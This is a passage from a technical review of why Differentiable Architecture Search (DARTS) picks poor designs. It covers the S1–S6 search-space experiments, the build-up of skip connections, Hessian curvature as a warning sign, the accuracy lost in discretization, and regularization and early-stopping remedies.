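The test with the noise operation is one of several in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, in which Zela, Elsken and colleagues looked for conditions that make DARTS fail. The original DARTS paper had reported good results, but other researchers had found the method no better than random search in some cases. Zela and colleagues built six search spaces, S1 to S6, ran DARTS in each and retrained the designs it chose from scratch. In every space, DARTS chose a worse design than others available there, and in the image spaces it did so while the search network's validation error looked good.

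### Four small search spaces

S1 to S4 keep the stacked cells of DARTS but cut the list of operations on each edge from eight to two or three.

| Space | Candidate operations on each edge |
|---|---|
| S1 | two, which differ from edge to edge |
| S2 | 3×3 convolution, skip connection |
| S3 | 3×3 convolution, skip connection, zero |
| S4 | 3×3 convolution, noise |

Zela and colleagues used DARTS itself to produce S1. They ran it on the full space, dropped the four operations with the lowest weights on each edge, ran it again and dropped two more. For S2 they took the two operations that occur most often in the cells Liu and colleagues had published. S1, S2 and S3 are all subsets of the original space, so they should be easier to search. S4 is an artificial space that includes a noise operation, which can only do harm, so a working search should reject it.

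The searches used the original DARTS settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, with three runs for each combination of space and dataset. A finished cell contains eight operations. In the normal cells that Zela and colleagues show for CIFAR-10, 60 of the 72 operations are skip connections: 8, 6 and 7 in the cells from S1, 7, 6 and 5 in those from S2, and 8, 7 and 6 in those from S3. The SVHN cells they show for these three spaces contain only skips. S3 includes the zero operation, yet its CIFAR-10 cells contain at least as many skips as those from S2, although Liu and colleagues had argued that including zero helps the search decide which connections to keep.

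In S4, the first CIFAR-10 search chose noise for five of the eight places in the normal cell, and the other two searches chose it for four and five. The normal cells shown for CIFAR-100 and SVHN also have noise in five places each. Each edge has only two candidates, noise and a convolution, so noise had more than half the share on all of these edges. The matching reduction cells, which shrink the image, contain no noise. The search could evidently separate noise from a convolution there, so a general inability to tell the two apart doesn't explain its choices in the normal cells.

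The next table gives the average test error, in percent, over three searches. The baseline is a random search that also trains a search network with shared weights, but uses that network to score randomly sampled designs instead of adjusting architecture weights.

| Dataset and method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DARTS | 4.66 | 4.42 | 4.12 | 6.95 |
| CIFAR-10, random search | 3.17 | 3.46 | 2.92 | 89.39 |
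| CIFAR-100, DARTS | 29.93 | 28.75 | 29.01 | 24.77 |
| CIFAR-100, random search | 25.81 | 22.88 | 24.58 | 30.01 |
| SVHN, DARTS | 9.88 | 3.69 | 4.00 | 2.90 |
| SVHN, random search | 2.64 | 2.57 | 2.89 | 3.42 |

Random search won all nine comparisons in S1 to S3. It also used shared weights, so weight sharing alone can't explain why DARTS did so badly there. The blend of operations, or the way gradients adjust it, must be part of the cause.

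DARTS beat random search in S4, so its gradients still limited the damage from noise better than random sampling did. The figure of 89.39% looks like an accuracy recorded as an error rate, because random search had an error rate of 8.07% on the same space and dataset in a separate comparison. The CIFAR-10 results for S2 and S4 also aren't comparable with those for S1 and S3, because the final networks for S2 and S4 were narrower.

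That separate comparison followed the full 2018 procedure, which briefly retrains four cells and chooses among them. This helped a lot in some cases. In S1, the selected DARTS design had errors of 3.84% on CIFAR-10 and 4.58% on SVHN, well below the averages in the table. But in S2 and S4 on CIFAR-10, the selected designs had errors of 4.85% and 7.20%, higher than the three-run averages. Random search with the same four attempts still outperformed DARTS in all nine comparisons in S1 to S3.

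### How the designs change during a search

The best designs in S1 to S4 are unknown because nobody has trained every design in those spaces. S5 is small enough to train them all. Each of its two kinds of cell has one intermediate node with two incoming edges, and each edge has three candidates: a convolution, a skip connection and max pooling. That makes $3^4 = 81$ designs. Zela and colleagues trained all of them beforehand, so they could measure the exact gap in test error between the design DARTS favored at a given point in its search and the best design in the space.

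On CIFAR-10, DARTS came close to the best design but began to move away from it at around epoch 40 of 50. The search network's validation error had leveled off by then and didn't rise as the gap widened. Random search stayed at about the same quality throughout and ended with a better design than DARTS did.

This experiment demonstrates the failure most clearly because it rules out most other explanations. The search space contained a good design, and the search had nearly found it before moving to a worse one. The optimizer wasn't stuck, since the validation error it was minimizing was low, but nothing in that error indicated that the design had become worse. People training an ordinary network can stop when the validation error rises, but DARTS minimizes that error directly, so this signal is unavailable.

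S1 to S4 show the same pattern. Zela and colleagues took the favored design every five epochs and retrained it from scratch. After a certain point in the search, the retrained designs' test error rose while the search network's validation error was still falling. The final validation scores are also weak evidence of which run went well. In S3 on CIFAR-10, the three search networks ended between 88.67% and 89.15% accuracy, but the retrained designs ranged from 94.70% to 96.66%.

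Zela and colleagues interpret the S5 result as the architecture weights overfitting the validation images, but it is more plausible that the weights came to suit the blended search network at the expense of the single design that the program would extract from it. Overfitting in the usual sense can't be the main cause, because S5 has only 12 architecture weights (four edges with three operations each), and 12 numbers can't hold much information about 25,000 images.

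In *DARTS+*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attribute the overfitting to the ordinary weights instead. They found that these weights could classify 99% of the training images correctly but only 88% of the validation images on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. They also searched for up to 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes, and fully trained the designs favored at different epochs. On all three datasets, longer searches produced cells with more skips and eventually worse designs.

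The timing of the collapse varied widely between datasets. The normal cell had acquired two skip connections by about epoch 35 on CIFAR-10, epoch 18 on CIFAR-100 and epoch 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. Liang and colleagues also tried other learning rates, other ways of splitting the data and randomly disabling skip connections during the search. These changes delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

A DARTS search on Tiny-ImageNet produced a network with a 46.1% error. A cell that DARTS had found on CIFAR-10 had an error of only 30.4% when moved to Tiny-ImageNet without further search. The cell from the direct search was full of skip connections, and its network had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 3.8 million for the network using the CIFAR-10 cell.

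PC-DARTS, a variant of DARTS, also seems to accumulate skip connections, though more slowly. It saves memory by sending only part of the data on each edge through the candidate operations. When Liang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 for much longer than its usual 50 epochs, the normal cell had two skips after 200 epochs and five after 600. They also let cells at different depths have different designs, and the first cells ended up with mostly convolutions and the last with mostly skips. This agrees with the layer-by-layer gradients that Movahedi and colleagues measured later.

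The rule for choosing which two inputs each node keeps might favor skips in an ordinary DARTS cell, but the failure also occurs without it. In the ImageNet search where Chu and colleagues saw DARTS remove 11 of 19 layers, the number of winning skips grew steadily even though the network was a single chain of layers, with no inputs to choose between.

### A search for depth estimation

S6 tests whether the problem also occurs outside image classification. The task is to estimate depth from two pictures taken side by side by predicting the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. The candidate operations are again a convolution, a skip connection and max pooling. Zela and colleagues show the normal cell from a search without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Max pooling fills five of its six places, and a convolution fills the sixth. Max pooling,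 which has no weights, can therefore dominate a cell just as skip connections can.

The retrained network had an average disparity error of 3.83 on new scenes. With the strongest augmentation during the search, the resulting design's error fell to 2.33. The search networks' validation errors ranked the two designs in the opposite order, at 4.49 for the first search and 7.45 for the second, so choosing by search score would have meant picking the much worse design. Part of this reversal is unsurprising, because augmentation makes the search network harder to train and the scores aren't strictly comparable across the two searches.

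### The benchmark on which DARTS was developed

Given these failures, the good results in the 2018 paper are surprising. Zela and colleagues returned to the full DARTS space and compared the original method with a repaired version, which runs the four searches with different amounts of regularization (techniques that limit overfitting). The table shows test error in percent, averaged over five repetitions of the best-of-four procedure.

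| Dataset | Original DARTS | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.91 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.58 | 18.01 |
| SVHN | 2.46 | 2.17 |

On CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues developed the method, the repair makes no difference. The gap is 0.04 points, while the standard deviation between repetitions is more than 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, with the same search space and settings, the original method is 2.6 points worse than the repaired one. The gap on SVHN falls between these two and is small but fairly consistent.

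The length of the search probably explains much of this. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the usual 50-epoch search ended 15 epochs after the second skip connection appeared on CIFAR-10, but 32 epochs after it appeared on CIFAR-100. They describe this fixed limit as an unacknowledged form of early stopping. Developers could have arrived at it unintentionally, since trying several settings and keeping those that give good CIFAR-10 networks will tend to favor a search that ends before the worst of the collapse.

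Small changes to the search expose the same failure on CIFAR-10. One is searching for 200 epochs instead of 50, as results from Movahedi and colleagues showed. Another is shortening the list of operations. The best-of-four error rises from 2.91% in the full space to 3.84% in S1, even though S1 consists of the operations that DARTS had ranked highest.

A program that builds models needs to be tested on held-out tasks as well as held-out images. The 2018 searches didn't use the CIFAR-10 test images, so accuracy on those images was a fair estimate of how well the chosen networks would classify new images of the same kind, but not of how well the builder would do on a new problem, because people had already adjusted the builder until it worked on CIFAR-10. Even testing it on a similar dataset, with images of the same size but more classes, would have revealed a problem that repeated runs on CIFAR-10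 did not.

The appeal of an automated builder is that it can be used on problems for which nobody has a good design yet, but nobody has tuned its settings for those problems. Every method has settings that someone has to tune somewhere, and a user who only cares about CIFAR-10 loses nothing if they were tuned there.

Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025), in *confopt*, a software library for comparing searches of this type, found that the field still relied heavily on the DARTS benchmark and that improvements were often within the margin of noise. Subbotko (2026), in *MIDAS*, lists CIFAR-10 accuracies for methods from the original DARTS to 2022, all of which lie between 97.00% and 97.51%.

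Jha and colleagues made nine variants of the DARTS space by combining three network shapes (wide, deep, or a single large cell) with three lists of operations (the usual list, the usual list without skips, and the usual list with an extra skip beside every operation that has weights). They ran seven search methods on each variant. The ranking of the methods changed substantially between variants, so a win on the standard benchmark is poor evidence for which method to use, even on similar spaces.

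Their protocol fixes two other weaknesses of the usual test. They train the final networks on images that the search never used, and they train each design with nine different sets of training settings, so that a design can't win just because it suits one of them.

S1 to S4 have become standard tests, and Subbotko was still reporting results on them in 2026. They were useful because nobody had tuned DARTS for them, but that advantage shrinks as people develop new methods with these spaces in mind.

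### Curvature as a warning sign

Since validation error does not show when the search is choosing a poor design, Zela and colleagues looked for another measurement that would. Earlier research on ordinary training had linked sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply in some or all directions, to worse performance on new data, and the team suspected a similar effect in the space of architectures.

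Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of validation loss with respect to the architecture weights. It gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most sharply. If the search sits at a minimum and the architecture weights move a distance $d$ in that direction, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{max} d^2$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the eigenvalue. For a move of length 1, an eigenvalue of 0.2 means a rise of 0.1, and an eigenvalue of 0.8 means a rise of 0.4.

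Zela and colleagues computed the Hessian on a random batch of images at intervals during the search. In S1 to S4, both the eigenvalue and the test error of the retrained designs grew during a standard DARTS search. *μDARTS* (2021) also reports that the eigenvalue keeps increasing in standard DARTS. Across 24 designs from S1 on CIFAR-10, Zela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.867 between test error and the eigenvalue averaged over the whole search, so a straight-line fit accounts for about three quarters of the variation in test error.

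That strong correlation doesn't show that high curvature makes the designs bad. The 24 designs came partly from standard DARTS and partly from searches with stronger regularization. Regularization affects how the convolutions train and how many skips survive, so it could lower the curvature and independently improve the designs. The rise over time is ambiguous for a similar reason. automl's *RobustDARTS*, the code release for these experiments, notes that skip connections gain weight during the search as the eigenvalue increases. The skips could be causing both the curvature and the bad designs.

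The individual runs give another reason for caution. Zela and colleagues list the final eigenvalue and the retrained accuracy for three standard DARTS runs in each of S1 to S4 on CIFAR-10. In S1, the run with the highest eigenvalue, 1.023, produced the best of the three designs. Across the four spaces there are 12 pairs of runs from the same space, and the run with the higher eigenvalue had the worse design in only 7 of them, about what chance would produce. The eigenvalues are noisy, since each comes from one batch at the end of a search, and an average over the whole search might predict quality better. But the results suggest that curvature distinguishes standard searches from regularized ones better than it predicts which standard search has produced a poor design.

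High curvature is evidently not enough to make a design bad. Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, modified the search and got an average error of 2.58% in S3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.12% for standard DARTS. They report that their good designs had rather high eigenvalues, and argue that the curvature at a single point can't describe the wider region around it. *DARTS-* (2020) points out that any method relying on such an indicator works only as well as the indicator correlates with the collapse.

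Curvature can still be a useful warning sign for standard DARTS even if it doesn't cause the problem. But it could be a cause, because discretization at the end of the search moves the architecture weights far from where the optimizer left them, and on a steep loss surface that move raises the loss a lot.

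## Accuracy lost when the blend is cut to one design

A DARTS search minimizes the loss of a blend, and the best blend may be far from any one design that the program could extract. Researchers call the accuracy lost during extraction the discretization gap. They measure it without further training by testing the search network, cutting it down to one design and testing it again with the same weights.

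### Flat and sharp optima

Suppose an edge blends a skip connection and a convolution, and the validation loss is lowest, at 0.30, when the skip's share $p$ is 0.6. Around that point the loss is roughly

$$L(p) = 0.30 + \tfrac{c}{2}(p - 0.6)^2$$

where $c$ is the curvature. Discretization keeps the skip, which moves $p$ to 1. If $c = 0.5$, the loss rises to 0.34. If $c = 5$, it rises to 0.70. The search can't tell these cases apart by their loss, because both optima have a loss of 0.30. Real cuts are often more drastic than this one. In the DARTS runs that Chu and colleagues examined, the largest share was only about 0.3, so even on that edge the cut replaced 70% of the blend.

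In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela and colleagues tested whether sharp optima lose more accuracy. They cut search networks down to single designs, kept the weights from the search, and measured how far validation accuracy fell. The largest drops were about 30 points. The rank correlation between drop and curvature was 0.736, and low curvature never came with a large drop.

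This matches the sketch above only loosely. Zela and colleagues measured curvature in the architecture weights, and a share of exactly 1 would need an infinitely large weight. Curvature at the optimum also describes only the effect of small changes, and discretization is a large one.

The immediate drop is also a different failure from poor accuracy after retraining. DARTS discards the search weights, so a 30-point drop does no harm in itself. The weights may have adapted to the blend, and the design may do well with weights trained for it alone. Conversely, if a search gave skip connections 99% of the blend on every edge, removing the other 1% might barely lower accuracy, but the network would still be poor after retraining.

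### Whether the largest weight marks the best operation

Zela and colleagues blamed the region where the search ends up. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, put much of the blame on how the program chooses operations from the search network. They argued that the network is often fine, but that the largest architecture weight doesn't mark the most useful operation. *Exploiting Operation Importance for Differentiable Neural Architecture Search* (2019) had already made that point about the weights, and added validation accuracy to its ranking of operations.

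Wang and colleagues measured an operation's strength by restricting one edge to that operation, training the rest of the search network until it converged again, and recording the validation accuracy. In S2, where every edge offers a skip and a convolution, the skip had the larger architecture weight on 12 of the 14 edges, but the convolution was stronger by this measure on half of them.

One explanation starts from residual networks, where successive layers refine one shared estimate, so swapping two of them should do limited damage. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, swaps cut accuracy from 92.69% to 9.83%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell only from 93.86% to 83.20% in a residual network and from 88.44% to 81.09% in a DARTS search network, so the search network seems to work like a residual one.

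If so, every edge is estimating the same target $m^*$. The skip offers the input $x$, which is already an estimate, and the convolution offers a new one, $o(x)$. Let $V_x$ and $V_o$ be the variances of their errors and $C$ the covariance between those errors. The shares that minimize the variance of the blend's error are

$$\theta_{skip} = \frac{V_o - C}{V_x + V_o - 2C}, \qquad \theta_{conv} = \frac{V_x - C}{V_x + V_o - 2C}$$

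The skip gets more weight when the convolution is less accurate on its own. Wang and colleagues expect $x$ to be the better estimate in a well-trained search network, because it comes from a complete blend on the previous edge. Consistent with this, the skip's lead grew as the search network's accuracy improved.

Suppose $V_x = 1$, $V_o = 3$ and $C = 0$. The skip gets 75% of the weight and the convolution 25%, and the blend's error variance is 0.75. Without the convolution, the error variance would be 1, the same as the edge's input. All of the improvement comes from mixing in the convolution, which discretization deletes because it has the smaller share.

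The published proof drops $C$ in its last step. Both formulas subtract the same $C$, so dropping it doesn't change which share is larger, but it does change the gap between them. With $C = 0.9$, the skip's share would be 95%. A more serious limitation is that the derivation doesn't explain why DARTS chose noise in S4. Random noise is a worse estimate of the target than even a moderately useful convolution, so it should get the smaller share.

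Wang and colleagues changed the rule for selecting the final design but kept the search the same. Their program picks an edge at random, removes each of its operations in turn, and measures the search network's validation accuracy without it. It keeps the operation whose removal lowers accuracy most, deletes the others on that edge, and trains the network for five epochs to recover before moving to the next edge. It then chooses each node's two inputs the same way. The table shows test errors on CIFAR-10, in percent.

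| Rule for choosing operations | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest architecture weight | 3.84 | 4.85 | 3.34 | 7.20 |
| Largest drop on removal | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| Largest drop on removal, all shares kept equal | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.58 |

The removal rule also produced the better design in all eight comparisons on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The first row matches errors that Zela and colleagues had already published, so it probably comes from different search networks. But on NAS-Bench-201, Wang and colleagues applied both rules to snapshots of the same networks. The designs chosen by largest weight got worse as the search went on, ending at 45.7% error, while those chosen by the removal rule ended at 11.89%.

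In the full DARTS space, the removal rule reduced the average error from 3.00% to 2.61%. Choosing by largest weight but still training between cuts reduced it to 2.85%, so a little over a third of the gain came from that training.

The last row of the table is evidence against the claim that the fault lies mainly in how a design is read from the blend. In that row, the program never adjusted the architecture weights, yet it beat the optimized version in 10 of 12 cases across the three datasets. On NAS-Bench-201 it cut the error from 11.89% to 6.20%, although it did worse in the full DARTS space (2.87% against 2.61%). If leaving the architecture weights alone often gives a better network to read from, optimizing them must do some damage of its own.

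Xiang, Dudziak and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Operation Scoring in Differentiable Architecture Search*, tested the rules against the known accuracies of all designs in NAS-Bench-201. For each edge, they ranked the operations by the best retrained accuracy still reachable after choosing each one. The architecture weights had a weak negative correlation with that ranking, and surprisingly, so did the strength measure that Wang and colleagues had treated as the standard. After one cut, the rest of the search network still contains every operation and can compensate, and light operations recover faster than convolutions.

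The removal score did better, with a correlation of about 0.4 at the first decision and 0.6 by the last, but that was still too low to find good designs reliably. Designs chosen with it had an average error of 45.72% on CIFAR-100, compared with 39.17% for designs picked at random. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the rule still favors skips, because removing a skip interrupts the path that carries most of the signal.

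Removing one operation at a time can also undervalue two convolutions with overlapping functions, since removing either one alone barely lowers accuracy. *Shapley-NAS* (2022) instead averages an operation's contribution over many subsets of the other operations.

### Networks with nothing to retrain

In logic-gate networks, retraining can't recover the accuracy lost when the blend is cut. Each neuron takes two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or OR, which have no weights to retrain. During training, the neuron blends all 16 with a softmax, much like a DARTS edge, and afterward the program keeps the function with the largest share. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) reported a loss of about 3 points on CIFAR-10. By their measure, 49.81% of the gates had never settled on a function.

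*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the option with the largest share is the wrong one to keep. A neuron gives 0.4 to "output A", 0.3 to "output B" and 0.3 to "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Rounded, that is exactly "A or B", but the program keeps "output A", which gets (0,1) wrong. The blend rounds to "A or B" even though that option has only a 0.3 share, because the other two options each agree with it on three of the four inputs.

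*PEML* (Chowdhury, Zawad and colleagues, 2026) bounds the change in loss from cutting a single choice to its winner. If the winner's share is at least $1 - \epsilon$, the cut changes the loss by at most $2L\epsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change. These small errors can add up across many choices, so the cut may still reduce accuracy even when every choice is nearly certain.

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves with a simple construction that the cut can lose accuracy even when each choice is nearly certain. Take 100 neurons, each with a 99% share on "output 0" and 1% on "output 1", and suppose the correct total is 1. The blend gets this right, because $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. After the cut, every neuron outputs 0, so the total is 0. A network with exactly one neuron set to 1 would have given the correct total. With 1,000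 neurons at 99.9%, each choice is more certain, but the error is just as large.

Gerlach also distinguishes the discretization gap from the gap between the chosen network and the best discrete network available. A bad blend may lose no accuracy when the program cuts it to one design, so the discretization gap can be zero even when the chosen network is far worse than the best one.

### Annealing, noise and hard choices

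Temperature annealing shifts the blend toward a single operation as the search proceeds. The program divides the architecture weights by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, and lowers $T$ over time. In the earlier example of a skip with a weight of 1.0 and a convolution with 0.5, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the skip's share from 62% to 99.3%. Cutting the blend to one design then removes very little, but annealing by itself only increases the share of whichever operation is already ahead.

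*DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses annealing to redesign the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each of the original model's 36 layers uses full attention, which compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with all earlier ones and requires a lot of computation on long texts. For nearly every layer, the search chooses between full attention, attention to the last 512 tokens, and "linear" attention, which keeps a compressed running state. It rewards matching the original model's output and penalizes computation. Only the architecture weights change during the search, so the operations can't adapt to the blend as they do in DARTS. A search takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, and the chosen design then gets further training.

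The table compares searches with and without annealing. The budget counts a full-attention layer as 1 and a 512-token layer as one eighth. A near-tie is a layer where the top two options differed by less than 0.2. RULER tests how well a model retrieves information from long texts.

| Annealing | Budget | Near-ties | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4.25 | 9 | 68.90 |
| Yes | 4.875 | 4 | 73.21 |
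| No | 8.375 | 7 | 85.56 |
| Yes | 9.0 | 6 | 87.47 |
| No | 18.5 | 7 | 90.97 |
| Yes | 17.75 | 5 | 91.30 |

In the first two pairs, the annealed design had a larger budget, which probably accounts for some of its lead. In the third, it had a smaller budget but still scored slightly higher. Because these scores were measured after further training, they don't isolate the accuracy lost in the cut. They do show that differentiable search can work well in a 2026 system. With equal further training and five full-attention layers, a DASH design scored 72.51, while a design from an earlier method that adds full-attention layers one at a time scored 58.08.

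Gumbel noise makes the choice random during training. The program draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each option, adds $-\log(-\log u)$ to the logarithm of the option's share, and picks the option with the highest total. Each option's chance of being picked equals its share, so a gate with a 62% share is picked 62% of the time. A softmax over the same noisy totals gives a version of this choice with usable gradients.

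Yousefi and colleagues argue that the noise also flattens the loss. To a first approximation, it adds a penalty of

$$\frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The omitted terms shrink like $1/\tau^3$, so the formula is most reliable at high temperatures, where the penalty is weak. At the low temperatures where it predicts strong flattening, the omitted terms may matter more than the penalty.

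Straight-through gradients bring training closer to the final network. The forward pass uses only the winning option, as the finished network will, while the backward pass computes gradients as if the network had run the blend. These gradients are biased because they belong to a different function from the one the network computed. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) uses this method to choose both the gates and the connections between them.

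Yousefi and colleagues combined noise with straight-through gradients, which cut the discretization gap by 98% and left no gates unsettled. Noise alone narrowed the gap, and adding straight-through gradients narrowed it further but slowed training. A small gap did not guarantee a good network, since the gap was small at every temperature they tried, but the best accuracy was 57.8% at a temperature of 1 and only 49.0% at 2.

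Hard choices have worked less well in other systems. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a network learning Boolean functions with Gumbel noise and straight-through gradients settled early on a poor combination and stalled at 88.5% accuracy, while a soft blend with annealing reached 100%. Chen and colleagues tried a straight-through version of DASH in pilot runs and found no consistent benefit.

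PEML searches for the structure of a small network that produces prompt vectors, which are learned numbers that steer a language model. Chowdhury and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the structure on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Cutting the blend to one design lost 0.7 points of accuracy with an ordinary softmax, 0.6 with Gumbel-softmax and 1.1 with straight-through. Final accuracies were 90.1%, 89.2% and 88.5% respectively, so Gumbel-softmax lost the least but ordinary softmax was the most accurate. The straight-through result is odd because that network already runs on single choices, so making them permanent should lose almost nothing.

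Cutting early and then continuing to train seems to help more reliably. In one of Gerlach's logic-gate networks, making all the cuts after 400,000 of 600,000 training steps gave 66.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.63% for cutting at the end. A more careful schedule, which fixed each gate once a score predicted that fixing it would reduce the loss, gave 66.25%.

That score multiplies the gradient at a neuron's output by the change in output that a gate would cause. It predicted the real effect of the cut well for the gate that already had the largest share, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.99 depending on the layer. But when Gerlach let the program pick whichever gate had the best score, the correlation turned negative in six of eight layers. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the gates with the best scores tended to change the output a lot. This is an example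 of extremal Goodhart within a single neuron. Many of the picks that changed the output least seemed to beat the largest-share gate on the validation images used to choose them, but the advantage disappeared on images not used in the choice.

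## Experiments that changed the search to prevent the failure

The explanations for the failure lead to different remedies. If high curvature makes the designs poor, the search should stop before the curvature rises. If skip connections win because the softmax makes them compete with the convolutions they help, the search should remove that competition. Researchers tried these and other changes between 2019 and 2022, and most gave better designs than the original DARTS. Because so many different remedies worked, the success of one is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. Cases where a remedy failed or had side effects are often more informative.

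### Stopping when the curvature rises

DARTS minimizes the validation loss, so that loss can't show when to stop. A stopping rule needs a measurement that the search isn't optimizing. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, their measure of curvature. They averaged it over five epochs around epoch $i$ to get $\bar\lambda(i)$, and ended the search when

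$$\frac{\bar\lambda(i-5)}{\bar\lambda(i)} < 0.75$$

They stopped the search once the smoothed eigenvalue had grown by more than a third in five epochs, and returned the design from epoch $i-5$. A rise from 0.30 to 0.42 would stop the search, because 0.30/0.42 is 0.71, but a rise from 0.30 to 0.38 would not.

The early-stopping rule lowered the average test error in all 12 combinations of S1 to S4 with the three image datasets. The biggest improvement was in S1 on SVHN, where the error fell from 9.88% to 2.80%, while in S1 on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 29.93% to 28.90%. Random search with shared weights still beat the early-stopped version in six of the nine comparisons in S1 to S3. Stopping early mostly avoided the worst designs without finding especially good ones.

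Early stopping didn't always avoid the worst designs. One early-stopped search in S3 on CIFAR-10 returned a normal cell in which all eight operations were skip connections. The stopping rule also requires second derivatives, which weren't available for some operations in the stereo-depth network, so Zela and colleagues couldn't test it there.

*DARTS-* argues that a rule like this can reject good designs. Its modified search produced good designs in most settings even though the eigenvalue kept growing. In one run, the team took the design the search favored every ten epochs and trained it from scratch. Accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.4% over the search, and the design with the highest eigenvalue was the most accurate of the five.

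The objection holds for the growth of the eigenvalue, but less clearly for its level. On CIFAR-10, the average eigenvalue at the end of the search was between 0.30 and 0.41 for the modified searches and between 0.39 and 0.85 for standard DARTS in the same four spaces. The clearest counterexample is S2, where the two methods had similar eigenvalues (0.41 for the modified search and 0.45 for standard DARTS) but average errors of 2.79% and 4.42%.

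### Regularizing the weights during the search

Zela and colleagues also tried to keep the curvature low by changing how they trained the ordinary weights. In some searches they increased the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. In others they masked random patches of the images and randomly switched off operations. They still trained all the final networks with the usual settings.

Switching off operations more often during the search made the search networks less accurate but improved the final designs. In the S4 search space on CIFAR-10, the search networks from three standard searches averaged 86.5% validation accuracy, and their retrained designs averaged 93.1%. When the probability of switching off an operation rose to a maximum of 0.6, the search networks reached only 74.6%, but the retrained designs averaged 96.5%.

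The stereo-depth search in S6 shows the same reversal across six strengths of data augmentation. The table gives average disparity errors. Zela and colleagues trained the final networks on rendered scenes and tested them on new scenes of the same kind and on scenes from *Sintel*, an animated film.

| Augmentation strength | Parameters of final network (millions) | Search network, validation error | Final network, same kind of scene | Final network, *Sintel* |
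|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.65 | 4.49 | 3.83 | 5.69 |
| 0.1 | 9.65 | 3.53 | 3.75 | 5.97 |
| 0.5 | 9.43 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 5.22 |
| 1.0 | 12.46 | 4.61 | 3.12 | 5.47 |
| 1.5 | 12.57 | 5.23 | 2.60 | 4.15 |
| 2.0 | 12.25 | 7.45 | 2.33 | 3.76 |

The final error on familiar scenes fell at every step, but the search network's error fell at first and then more than doubled. The search with the lowest validation error used a strength of 0.5, and its design had a final error 45% higher than the best design's.

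Size explains little of this improvement, although the designs also grew and bigger networks are often more accurate. The networks grew by about a third between strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but the error fell only from 3.37 to 3.12. Between 1.0 and 2.0, the error fell from 3.12 to 2.33 while the networks became slightly smaller. Size may matter more in the corresponding test of the L2 penalty. Tripling the penalty cut the error from 3.25 to 2.30, but the design also grew from 11.0 to 13.9 million parameters, and stronger penalties did not reduce the error further.

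A search for language-modeling cells gave a similar result. As the L2 penalty increased ninefold, the search network predicted validation text less well, but the median final network predicted test text better.

These results leave open how much regularization to use. Too much can do harm. In S5, the strongest L2 penalties raised the error of both the search network and the chosen design. Because the search network's validation error doesn't show which amount is best, Zela and colleagues recommended RobustDARTS, the repaired version that beat DARTS on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It briefly retrains the designs from its four searches and keeps the best, so the final choice relies on a better measurement as well as a better search.

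Varying the L2 penalty does not always help. In S1 on SVHN, this version had an error of 4.79%, slightly worse than the 4.58% of DARTS when each had four attempts. On CIFAR-100, random search still beat it in S1, S2 and S3.

Zela and colleagues report that searches with more L2 regularization usually produced cells made only of convolutions. This is evidence against the explanation that searches favored skip connections only because they had an advantage over convolutions. The L2 penalty applies only to operations with weights, so it should put convolutions at a disadvantage but not skip connections. If that explanation were right, a larger penalty should have produced more skip connections.

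This fits the explanation of Liang and colleagues, who blamed overfitting of the ordinary weights. A convolution that has adapted to chance features of the training images contributes less on validation images than it would after proper training. A skip connection has no weights, so it can't overfit in this way, and regularization narrows the difference between the two.

Flatness explains the results less well. In S1 on CIFAR-10, raising the maximum probability of switching off an operation from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the average eigenvalue from 0.21 to 0.27, yet the designs' accuracy rose from 96.4% to 96.9%. In S3, one of the three searches with the 0.6 setting produced a design with only 94.6% accuracy, although its eigenvalue of 0.275 was about the same as those of the other two, which produced better designs.

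### Separating the operations

Chu and colleagues tested their competition account by replacing the softmax with a separate gate for each operation, $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$. A skip connection's gate can then open fully without closing the gate of the convolution next to it. Left alone, the gates spread out between 0 and 0.6, which made discretization ambiguous. The team therefore added a loss that is lowest when all $N$ gates are at 0 or 1:

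$$L_{0\text{-}1} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\sigma(\alpha_i) - 0.5\right)^2$$

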